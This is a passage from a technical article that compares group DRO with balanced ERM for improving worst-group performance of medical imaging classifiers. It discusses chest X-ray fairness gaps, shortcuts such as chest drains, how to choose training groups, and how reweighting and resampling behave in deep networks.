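# Group DRO or balanced training data: which does more for the worst-served patients in medical imaging?

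## The two training objectives and the problem they address

A medical image classifier is a program that learns from labelled scans or photographs to estimate how likely a new image is to show a given disease. Developers usually report its performance as one number for all test patients, which can look good even when the classifier performs much worse for some patients than for others.

F-CAD, a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, is an example. *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* reports its results in community screening, with a laboratory test for the bacterium as the reference. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.86 overall, 0.91 for people under 65 and 0.80 for people 65 or older. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above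 a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one older person with tuberculosis and one without, F-CAD scores the one without it higher about one time in five, compared with about one time in eleven for people under 65.

Other programs show the same weakness. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* compared two versions of another tuberculosis detection program in South Africa and Lesotho. The newer version was clearly better overall, but both did worse in older people. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found much lower AUROC in older patients for every model they trained to recognise normal X-rays. Those networks are now old, but the age gap persists in newer ones. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*,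 tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image networks. AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 101 of them, and in 64 when patients were compared only within the same hospital. Their test measures the gap between the best and worst bands, regardless of which bands those are. Older patients don't always fare worst. *CLARiTy* (2025), a chest X-ray model tested on images from the US National Institutes of Health, had its lowest AUROC in patients under 40, at 0.749 against roughly 0.80 in every older band.

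Two changes to training might help the worst-served patients. Balanced empirical risk minimisation gives every group of patients equal weight and otherwise trains as usual. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Which method helps these patients more depends on the data, how the groups are defined and how well each method is tuned. Balanced empirical risk minimisation is the simpler method but a serious option, since no method beat it in Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray comparison.

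### What an average rewards

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is the ordinary way to train a classifier. Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one image. Medical classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when the model is confidently wrong and the probability is only 0.01.

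Nothing in the formula mentions groups, but one can sort its terms by group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images and an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

ERM weights each group by its share of the training data. If one group has 9,000 images and another has 1,000, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so a small decrease in the large group's average loss offsets an increase nine times as big in the small group's.

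Suppose training could produce any of three models. The numbers below are invented, and they are error rates rather than losses because error rates are easier to follow.

| Model | Errors in the group of 9,000 | Errors in the group of 1,000 | Errors over all images | Mean of the two group rates | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 35% | 7.1% | 19.5% | 35% |
| B | 6% | 22% | 7.6% | 14% | 22% |
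| C | 14% | 18% | 14.4% | 16% | 18% |

ERM leads to model A, which makes 710 errors in 10,000 images, the fewest of the three. Its overall accuracy of 92.9% does not show that it is wrong on more than a third of the small group.

Real networks do this too. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used ERM to train a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. The network classified 94.8% of all test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group.

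Balanced ERM produces model B. It still minimises an average loss, but it reweights or resamples the data so that every group counts equally, whatever its size.

Group DRO leads to model C. It minimises the largest group loss by raising the weights of groups with high loss during training, so even a large group gets extra weight if the model does badly on it.

In the table, going from A to B adds 180 errors in the large group and removes 130 in the small one, which many people would accept. Going from B to C adds 720 errors in the large group and removes 40 in the small one. Group DRO still selects C because its objective includes only the worst group. The tradeoff may be less stark in real data, where a single model is often best or nearly best on both criteria.

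A better network may not be enough to close the gaps between patient groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, to eight diagnostic labels. The most elaborate had the best overall AUROC on all eight (for pneumonia, 0.855 compared with 0.791 for the simplest), but the differences between groups defined by race, sex and X-ray view shrank for some labels and grew for others.

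### Raising the worst group or closing the gap

Group DRO aims for minimax fairness, under which the fairer of two models is the one that does better for its worst-served group. Group fairness instead means equality between groups. A common version, equalised odds, requires the model to catch the same share of diseased patients and wrongly flag the same share of healthy patients in every group.

These goals can conflict. If we add a model D to the table, with 20% errors in both groups, it has no gap and so beats C by the standard of group fairness, yet both groups are worse off than under C. Narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down. D is a more extreme case because the worse-served group is also worse off.

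*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of fairness methods across ten medical imaging datasets, suggests that the right fairness standard depends on how a model is used. If a model allocates scarce intensive care beds, giving more to one group leaves fewer for the others, and equality matters in its own right. Diagnosis is different, because a correct reading for one patient takes nothing from another. This distinction seems right, and it is why worst-group performance is the main measure for comparing balanced ERM with group DRO. Zhang and colleagues also point out that one can always make a minimax-fair model equal by degrading its performance on the better-served groups, while making an equal model minimax-fair is much harder.

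### Ranking, thresholds and probabilities

What "worst-served" means depends on the measure. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks positive images above negative ones. To act on the model's scores, a hospital also needs a threshold above which the model flags an image. Recall (also called sensitivity) is then the share of positive images that the model flags, and specificity is the share of negative images that it does not flag.

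Many chest X-ray papers use the label "No Finding" as their main task, and its error rates are easy to misread. The positive cases are the normal X-rays, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, and low specificity means missed disease.

A model can perform well for a group on one measure and badly on another. *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* reports results for 525 patients with fever and a shortage of white blood cells. AUROC was 0.906 for patients under 60 and 0.867 for those 60 and over, a difference that chance could easily explain. Specificity at the chosen threshold was 79.8% for the younger group but 52.7% for the older, so the program flagged nearly half of the older patients who had no pneumonia. Lotfinia and colleagues found something similar for race. Within each of two hospitals, none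 of their 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and in 54 at the other. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall, which preserves the ranking within the group but puts more of its members above the threshold.

The distinction matters because a gap at the threshold may not require retraining. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed only the thresholds for rare findings on one chest X-ray dataset. The share of rare findings missed in the worst age group fell from 63% to 13%, though the numbers are rough because the test set had just 56 positive cases of these findings. Rare-finding alerts rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. A gap in AUROC means the model ranks cases less well within one group than another. Changing the threshold can't fix that,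 but changing the training objective might.

An overall AUROC is also not an average of the group AUROCs, because it includes comparisons between patients in different groups. *CLARiTy* scored 0.803 on X-rays taken from back to front, 0.786 on those from front to back and 0.808 on both kinds together, which is higher than on either alone. Presumably the kind of X-ray is related to how ill the patient is, which helps to rank patients across the two groups but not within either one.

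Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns a 30% chance of disease to many images, about 30% of them should show it. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot in general be calibrated within each group and also satisfy equalised odds in its probabilities, so enforcing equal error rates may make those probabilities misleading.

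### Why groups differ

A model may perform poorly on some patients because it saw too few examples of them in training. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results that largely fit this explanation. On three public datasets, performance followed the age make-up of the training data. In the dataset where people over 65 made up only 11.9% of patients, specificity for them fell to 0.103.

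But scarcity can't fully explain the gap for age. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection that Zhang and colleagues used, people aged 60 and over supply more than half of the data. The oldest band, those over 80, makes up 13.5%, and the youngest, those between 18 and 40, makes up 14.8%, yet the models still rank the older patients worse. Giving the age bands equal weight would barely change the balance between these two.

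Prevalence also differs by age. In the same data, 63% of X-rays from the youngest band are labelled "No Finding", against 23% from the oldest. A model can therefore treat signs of age as signs of disease, which improves its overall ranking but does little to help it distinguish 85-year-olds with disease from those without. This is one form of spurious correlation, a link between an image feature and the diagnosis that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. Zong and colleagues mention another, in which a model can learn to base its diagnosis on the ink marks that dermatologists draw next to suspicious moles.

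Labels can be less accurate for some groups than for others. When a radiologist on Zhang and colleagues' team reread 1,200 reports that software had labelled "No Finding", the labels were least accurate for patients over 80. Wrong labels impair the model's training and make correct predictions count as errors in testing.

Some cases are also harder to diagnose. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, AUROC was 0.90 for HIV-negative people and 0.83 for HIV-positive people. Radiologists reading for tuberculosis also did worse on HIV-positive people, with average recall falling from 83% to 66%.

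Both objectives change how much each group counts in training. This directly addresses scarcity and sometimes a spurious correlation, but it cannot correct a wrong label or add information that an image lacks. Zong and colleagues think it may be impossible to separate these causes in a real dataset, which is a good reason not to expect one method to work best on every dataset.

### The datasets behind most of the evidence

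Much of the evidence on this question comes from four public collections. The X-ray counts below are from Zhang and colleagues, and the skin image counts are from Zong and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 376,206 chest X-rays from 65,152 patients in Boston | Software extracts findings from radiologists' reports | Age, sex, race, insurance, X-ray view |
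| CheXpert | 222,792 chest X-rays from 64,427 patients at Stanford | Software extracts findings from radiologists' reports | Age, sex, race, insurance, X-ray view |
| HAM10000 | 9,948 images of skin lesions | Seven diagnoses, which Zong and colleagues merge into benign and malignant | Age, sex |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,012 images of skin conditions | Three categories, merged in the same way | Skin type, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) |

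Counts vary from paper to paper, mostly because researchers discard different images. Labels also vary by the program used to produce them. Zhang and colleagues used a rule-based program and Gupta and colleagues used a later one called CheXbert, so their AUROCs on MIMIC-CXR are not directly comparable. Even when the same program labels both datasets, "No Finding" applies to 40% of images in MIMIC-CXR and 10% in CheXpert, a large difference for a model trained at one hospital and used at the other.

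Zong and colleagues' benign class for the skin dataset HAM10000 includes basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that rarely spreads. In Fitzpatrick17k, the two darkest skin types make up 13.5% of the images. No dataset in the table records everything that might matter, and a model can fail a group that the dataset doesn't record.

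## Choosing the groups

Balanced ERM and group DRO both need a group for every training image, and they help the worst-served patients only if the grouping reflects whatever makes the model fail on them. Alloula and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, found that a poor grouping can leave both methods worse than ordinary ERM. (Other methods infer groups from a model's mistakes when nobody has recorded them.)

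### What can define a group

Demographic groups are based on patient attributes such as age, sex, race or skin type. Hospitals often record these, and people usually have them in mind when they ask whether a model is fair.

Acquisition groups are based on how the image was taken (the hospital, the scanner, the X-ray view) or what equipment is visible in it (a pacemaker, a chest drain). These attributes can occur together. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) notes that in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, images from one machine have an "R" in the corner, so a network could recognise the machine from that letter alone.

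A developer can also define groups by both an attribute and the diagnosis, which matters most when the two are spuriously correlated. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Suppose 500 of 1,000 X-rays show a drain, and 400 of those 500 patients have a pneumothorax, compared with 100 of the 500 without a drain. The drain and no-drain groups are already the same size, so giving them equal weight changes nothing, and a model that predicts pneumothorax whenever there is a drain is still right 80% of the time. Splitting by drain and diagnosis gives four groups of 400, 100, 100 and 400. If each group counts equally, that model is right only half the time, and it has to learn other features of the X-ray to do better.

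Groups that combine several attributes, such as age and race, can reveal a problem that doesn't appear when each attribute is examined alone, but they quickly become tiny. The PadChest machine with the "R" marker had only four pneumothorax cases. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) grouped CT scans by sex and diagnosis, and had five training scans from women with squamous cell carcinoma. A network can memorise five scans, and giving them extra weight then does little for new patients in the same group.

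It also matters whether a network can recognise the group from the image. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) trained classifiers to predict group membership for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. If a network can't tell two groups apart, it has to treat their images the same way, and reweighting only shifts the compromise between them.

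### The sex gap in chest X-rays

Defining the groups by the attribute that the worst-served patients share can go wrong. One example is the gap between men and women in chest X-ray models.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained classifiers on CheXpert and on the X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 0%, 50% or 100% women in the training set. For most diseases, the classifiers did not perform better on whichever sex dominated the training set, which is evidence against underrepresentation as the cause of the performance gap between men and women. For pneumothorax in the NIH data, AUROC was higher for men even when the network had trained only on women. In CheXpert, AUROC for the same disease was higher for women.

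One popular explanation for the gap was that breast tissue obscures the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, which slightly lowered performance for both sexes but did not close the gap. Anatomy also does not easily explain why the gap reverses between datasets. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, large pneumothorax gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The runs with 50% women are in effect balanced ERM with sex as the group, so balancing by sex did not remove the gap.

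Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a better explanation in *Slicing Through Bias*. They clustered test images by the network's internal features, and the clusters with the best and worst predictions led them to suspect chest drains. The network predicted pneumothorax with consistently higher confidence when a drain was present, in both sexes and both datasets, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

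Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of the men had a drain compared with 42.8% of the women, so the men's cases were easier to detect. In CheXpert, men and women with pneumothorax had drains about equally often, but among patients without it, 23.0% of men had a drain compared with 14.7% of women. That difference would produce more false alarms in men, which fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues saw.

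Olesen and colleagues then tested this on CheXpert. With the natural mix of drains in the test set, AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains cause much of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining gap, and differences in other illnesses might contribute.

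Their explanation for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, is less certain. Among patients without the condition, 95% of the images they checked in the worst cluster showed heart monitor (ECG) wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. A network that uses wires as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But they labelled only 100 images per cluster, without expert readers, and did not report whether balancing the data for wires removes the sex gap.

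Overlapping attributes are also a problem in mammography. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* considered race, age, breast density and imaging findings together. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the tissue pattern, raised the risk of a miss.

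### Fifteen groupings compared

What happens to a model trained with sex as the group when drains cause the gap between the sexes? Alloula and colleagues deliberately set up this kind of situation. Each of their datasets has a label Y, an attribute A that is spuriously correlated with Y, and another attribute S. In their CheXpert experiment, Y is pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), A is the presence of a pacemaker and S is sex. The other three datasets contain handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

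The design is semi-synthetic. The X-rays are real, but the researchers chose which ones to include so that pacemakers and effusion would usually occur together. The pattern holds for 95% of the training images in one S group and 80% in the other, or 87.5% overall. In the test set, A and Y are unrelated.

On CheXpert, ERM's accuracy was 0.898 on validation images with the same bias as the training data, and 0.659 on the unbiased test set. The validation results would have misled a developer into thinking sex was the bigger problem, because accuracy differed by 0.116 between the sexes and by 0.058 between images with and without pacemakers. On the unbiased test set, the gap was 0.052 for sex and 0.220 for pacemakers.

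The researchers report training 306 models with several methods, including group DRO and resampling, and averaged each result over three random seeds. For those two methods they compared 15 groupings:

- A, S or Y alone, A with Y, S with Y, and all three together
- images that follow the A–Y pattern against images that break it
- the A-with-Y and S-with-Y groups, each randomly split in half
- completely random groups
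- A with Y at five levels of label noise

Compared with ERM, the best groupings raised AUROC on the unbiased test set by more than 0.07, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08. The table gives accuracy for the worse-served S group and the gap between the two S groups, averaged across all four datasets and across both methods, group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy across S | Accuracy gap across S |
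|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| S | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| A | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Y | 0.696 | 0.077 |
| S with Y | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| A with Y, 50% label noise | 0.741 | 0.056 |
| Follows or breaks the A–Y pattern | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| A with Y | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Y, S and A | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Neither grouping by S nor grouping by S with Y helped the worse-served S group. Grouping by A with Y, which ignores S, raised that group's accuracy by more than seven points. The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.02), so it is safer to read that row as showing no benefit than as showing harm.

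Neither splitting the groups randomly in half nor using finer real categories in the comments data made much difference. Alloula and colleagues conclude that extra groups rarely hurt. That seems reasonable when the groups are still fairly large, but I wouldn't extend it to groups of five scans.

Only one of the four datasets is medical, and it has 3,225 images. The researchers also built in a strong spurious correlation and tested for it, so the results don't show which grouping is best when a group is scarce, has poor labels or is harder to diagnose.

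### Why both methods depend on the same grouping

Group DRO and resampling gave similar results for a given grouping, and a small calculation shows why. Y, S and A each take two values, which makes eight cells. In the unbiased test set, every cell has a share of 1/8, or 0.125. The training shares are very different:

| Y | S | A | Share in training | After balancing A with Y | After balancing all three |
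|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2375 | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2375 | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.114 | 0.125 |

Give each group $g$ a weight $w_g$, with the weights summing to 1. A cell $j$ in group $g$ then has the share

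$$P^w(j) = w_g\,\frac{P_{\text{train}}(j)}{\sum_{l \in g} P_{\text{train}}(l)}$$

The fraction does not depend on the weights. Resampling makes all the $w_g$ equal, and group DRO adjusts them during training, but neither can change the proportions of the cells within a group. If a grouping puts pacemaker patients with and without effusion in the same group, no choice of weights can change the ratio between them.

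The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the reweighted data is from the unbiased distribution, and is zero when they match:

$$D(P_{\text{unbiased}} \,\|\, P^w) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{P^w(j)}$$

Each training share occurs twice in the table, so before any reweighting the divergence is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 1.9 + \ln 0.1 + \ln 1.6 + \ln 0.4\right) = 0.527$$

The numbers inside the logarithms are the shares multiplied by 8. Balancing by S, A or Y alone, or by S and Y together, leaves the divergence at 0.527, because those groups are already equal in size. Balancing by A and Y together reduces it to 0.113. The remaining divergence comes from an imbalance in S, where one group has only 37% of the total weight and only a fifth of the weight on images that break the pattern. Balancing by all three reduces the divergence to 0.

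The paper prints the divergence in the opposite direction, from $P^w$ to $P_{\text{unbiased}}$. That formula gives 0.344 before reweighting and 0.098 after balancing A with Y, so the published figures of 0.527 and 0.113 are for the direction used here. The order of these groupings is the same in both directions, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

Across the datasets, the lowest divergence that a grouping allows was strongly correlated with AUROC on the unbiased test set, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. For most groupings, that divergence is either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects whether a grouping can break the link between A and Y. If it can't, a developer gets the drawbacks of a more complicated training method without any improvement in the data, which is probably why random groups tended to do worse than ERM.

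### Errors in the group labels

Group labels, such as whether an X-ray shows a drain, often come from another model, which makes mistakes. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a drain detector for CheXpert that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They kept only the X-rays with very high or very low drain scores. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a detector that was 97.1% accurate on NIH images, and warns that the detector's labels may still contain some noise.

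Alloula and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by replacing some of the A-with-Y labels with random ones, drawn in the proportions of the training data. Performance fell noticeably once the noise exceeded 10%, but both methods still beat ERM at 50%. In theory, group DRO could handle heavy noise better because its weights need not be equal. At 50% noise, the lowest divergence it could reach is 0.118, compared with 0.189 for resampling, though actual training may not reach the weights needed for this.

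Unlike random errors, a detector's mistakes may all be in the same kind of patient, because it is more likely to miss a thin or partly hidden drain. A 5% error rate could then do more damage than these experiments suggest, especially in a small group, where a few wrong labels make up a large share of the labels.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Alloula and colleagues knew the cause because they had created it. An ordinary dataset may not include the attribute that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases in a dataset that can affect a model's performance.

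Their clearest example is again pneumothorax. A network had an AUROC of 0.87 on NIH X-rays overall, but 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment. Those without one are the patients who most need someone to notice the problem, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients who needed the model least. (Drain labels for this dataset vary a lot: Olesen and colleagues worked with labels that put the share below 50%.)

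That network is now old, but newer models can have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that every vision-language model it tested detected pneumothorax better in images with drains. Kina and Petersen trained an ERM network on data in which drains and pneumothorax were strongly linked. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test data where all the pneumothorax patients and none of the others had drains, and 0.226 when this was reversed. In the reversed test, the network ranked a patient with only a drain above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax more than three times in four.

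Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups. One is to list the clinically distinct forms of a disease in advance and label the test images accordingly. For a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994, this showed a sensitivity of 0.981 overall but 0.900 for subtle fractures, of which there were only 38. This method can't find a group that nobody thought to list. Another is to have a radiologist look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the team noticed the missing drains, though a reviewer can easily overlook a rare failure.

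Clustering the images by the network's features takes less expert time. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, a difference a reviewer would quickly spot. On a set of bone X-rays, the same technique did not separate the groups the team already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation in the images, so their features may not contain the attribute of interest.

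In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a more recent clustering method to a model that detects an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes. Part of this difference arises because the method uses the model's own predictions to form the clusters. The worst cluster, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, consisted largely of images that the model had called positive, which helps a developer find the model's errors but not their cause.

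Acquisition attributes such as the X-ray view had the strongest associations with the clusters, and one of the worst-performing clusters contained many images with pacemakers. When the researchers used membership of that cluster to define the groups for group DRO, balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and they did not try balanced ERM.

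### A procedure

The evidence supports keeping two decisions separate: which groups to measure, and which groups to train on. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. Decide which patients the model must serve well and measure performance for each of those groups throughout. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment as things to check. Changing the training groups later should not change this list.
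2. Train an ordinary ERM model and look for gaps. For each gap, check whether the groups also differ in diagnosis, X-ray view, equipment, hospital or other illnesses.
3. Ask a radiologist to review false positives and false negatives, using clusters to decide which images to look at first. If a pattern turns up, label that attribute in at least part of the test set.
4. Test the suspected cause before retraining. Make the attribute equally common in both groups of the test set, within each diagnosis if there are enough images, and see whether the gap shrinks.
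5. Choose training groups that match the cause. For a spurious correlation, combine the attribute with the diagnosis. If a group is simply scarce, the attribute alone may be enough. Some causes call for something else: front-to-back X-rays magnify the heart, for example, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest taking another image when that makes the result ambiguous.
6. Count the images in every resulting group, in the validation and test sets as well as in training. Merge groups that are too small to learn from or measure, but keep apart the cases that follow a spurious correlation and the cases that break it. If the group labels came from a model, check a sample by hand in each group.
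7. If no cause emerges, keep ERM as the default. Alloula and colleagues advise against using either method on attributes with no known connection to the problem. Trying a few plausible groupings is still cheap, provided that ERM remains one of the candidates and the developer is willing to choose it.

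## Training the balanced baseline

Once every training image has a group label, balanced ERM takes little extra work. The three common ways to implement it have the same objective, but with deep networks they can produce quite different models. A badly trained balanced baseline will make group DRO look better than it is.

### One objective, three implementations

With $K$ groups, balanced ERM minimises the plain mean of the group losses:

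$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{bal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} L_g(\theta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n}{K n_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of image $i$. The right-hand form is reweighting, which multiplies each image's loss by $n/(K n_g)$. For groups of 9,000 and 1,000 images, the weights are $10{,}000/(2 \times 9{,}000) = 0.556$ and $10{,}000/(2 \times 1{,}000) = 5$, so each group's weights add up to 5,000.

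Only the nine-to-one ratio of the weights affects the objective, but their size can affect training. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) give the larger class a weight of 1 and the smaller class a proportionally higher weight, which here would be 9. The average weight is then 1.8 instead of 1. With plain gradient descent, this acts like a learning rate 1.8 times higher and weakens any weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) relative to the loss, so settings tuned for one scale may not suit the other.

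Resampling changes how often the network sees each image, without changing the loss. For each place in a batch, the program picks a group with equal probability, then a random image from that group. In 10,000 draws, each image from the small group is drawn five times on average, and each image from the large group 0.556 times.

Subsampling keeps all 1,000 images of the small group and a random 1,000 of the large one. It discards the other 8,000 before training starts.

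For any fixed model, the expected loss in all three cases is the mean of the group losses, but the batches differ. If a group makes up 1% of the data and batches hold 64 images, about 53% of ordinary batches contain no images from that group. When one of its images does appear, reweighting multiplies that image's loss by 50. Resampling puts about 32 of the group's images in every batch, which makes updates steadier but repeats the same few images many times.

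### Class, attribute or both

"Balanced" can refer to the diagnosis labels, to a patient attribute or to the two combined. The table shows how each kind of balancing would affect the "No Finding" task in MIMIC-CXR, calculated from the group sizes and prevalences that Zhang and colleagues report.

| What counts equally | Weight of patients over 80 | "No Finding" share, ages 18–40 | "No Finding" share, over 80 |
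|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 13.5% | 63% | 23% |
| The two labels | 12.5% | 72% | 31% |
| The four age bands | 25% | 63% | 23% |
| Each age band with each label | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last row breaks the link between age and the label, so only there does a model gain nothing from treating signs of age as signs of disease. (It also moves the training data a long way from real prevalence, which distorts the predicted probabilities.)

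Zhang and colleagues' balanced ERM belongs in the third row because it resamples by race, sex or age, but not by label. Their finding that no method beat it is therefore little evidence about balancing by attribute and label together.

Other studies use these terms differently. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, use "reweighting" to mean resampling. LaBonte and colleagues call resampling "upsampling" and subsampling "subsetting", and they mostly balance classes. Some developers balance only partly. *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (2026) has eight groups defined by sex and diagnosis, and raises the sampling weight of just one, women with a rare diagnosis, until that group appears in nearly every batch.

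### Why fixed weights can stop mattering

A small model can't fit every training label, and the weights on the training examples determine which ones it gets wrong. A large network may be able to fit them all, which leaves no training errors for the weights to redistribute. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$.

1. Suppose some parameter vector $w$ of length 1 classifies every training image correctly. Then every margin $m_i = y_i\, (w \cdot x_i)$ is positive.
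2. Cross-entropy is still above zero. Multiplying $w$ by a scale $s$ greater than 1 changes no classification but lowers every loss, so training keeps increasing $s$.
3. When $s$ is large, the loss on image $i$ is close to $e^{-s m_i}$. With weights $q_i$, the total is

$$\sum_i q_i\, e^{-s m_i} = \sum_i e^{-(s m_i - \ln q_i)}$$

4. A weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in $s m_i$. Between weights of 5 and 0.556, the shift is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. At $s = 1$ this is worth a margin difference of 2.2, but at $s = 100$ it is worth only 0.022.
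5. As $s$ keeps growing, the images with the smallest margins dominate the sum whatever their weights, and the direction of the parameters approaches the max-margin classifier:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\; \min_i\; y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$$

The weights do not appear in this formula, so ERM and reweighting end at the same classifier. Resampling also ends there, because repeating an image does not change its margin. Subsampling can end at a different classifier, because it may remove the images that set the smallest margin.

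In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. This covers group DRO when its weights settle. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that, for squared loss, a very wide network behaves in nearly the same way. Their theorems assume such networks and very long training, so ordinary training may not come near the limit the theorems describe.

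In experiments on real networks, the effect does fade. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. Models with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some noise, but it's hard to see much effect of the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why this happens.

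### Why small groups lose out

Ending at the same classifier as ERM is a problem because that classifier often serves some groups poorly. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attribute this to training favouring solutions that memorise as few examples as possible.

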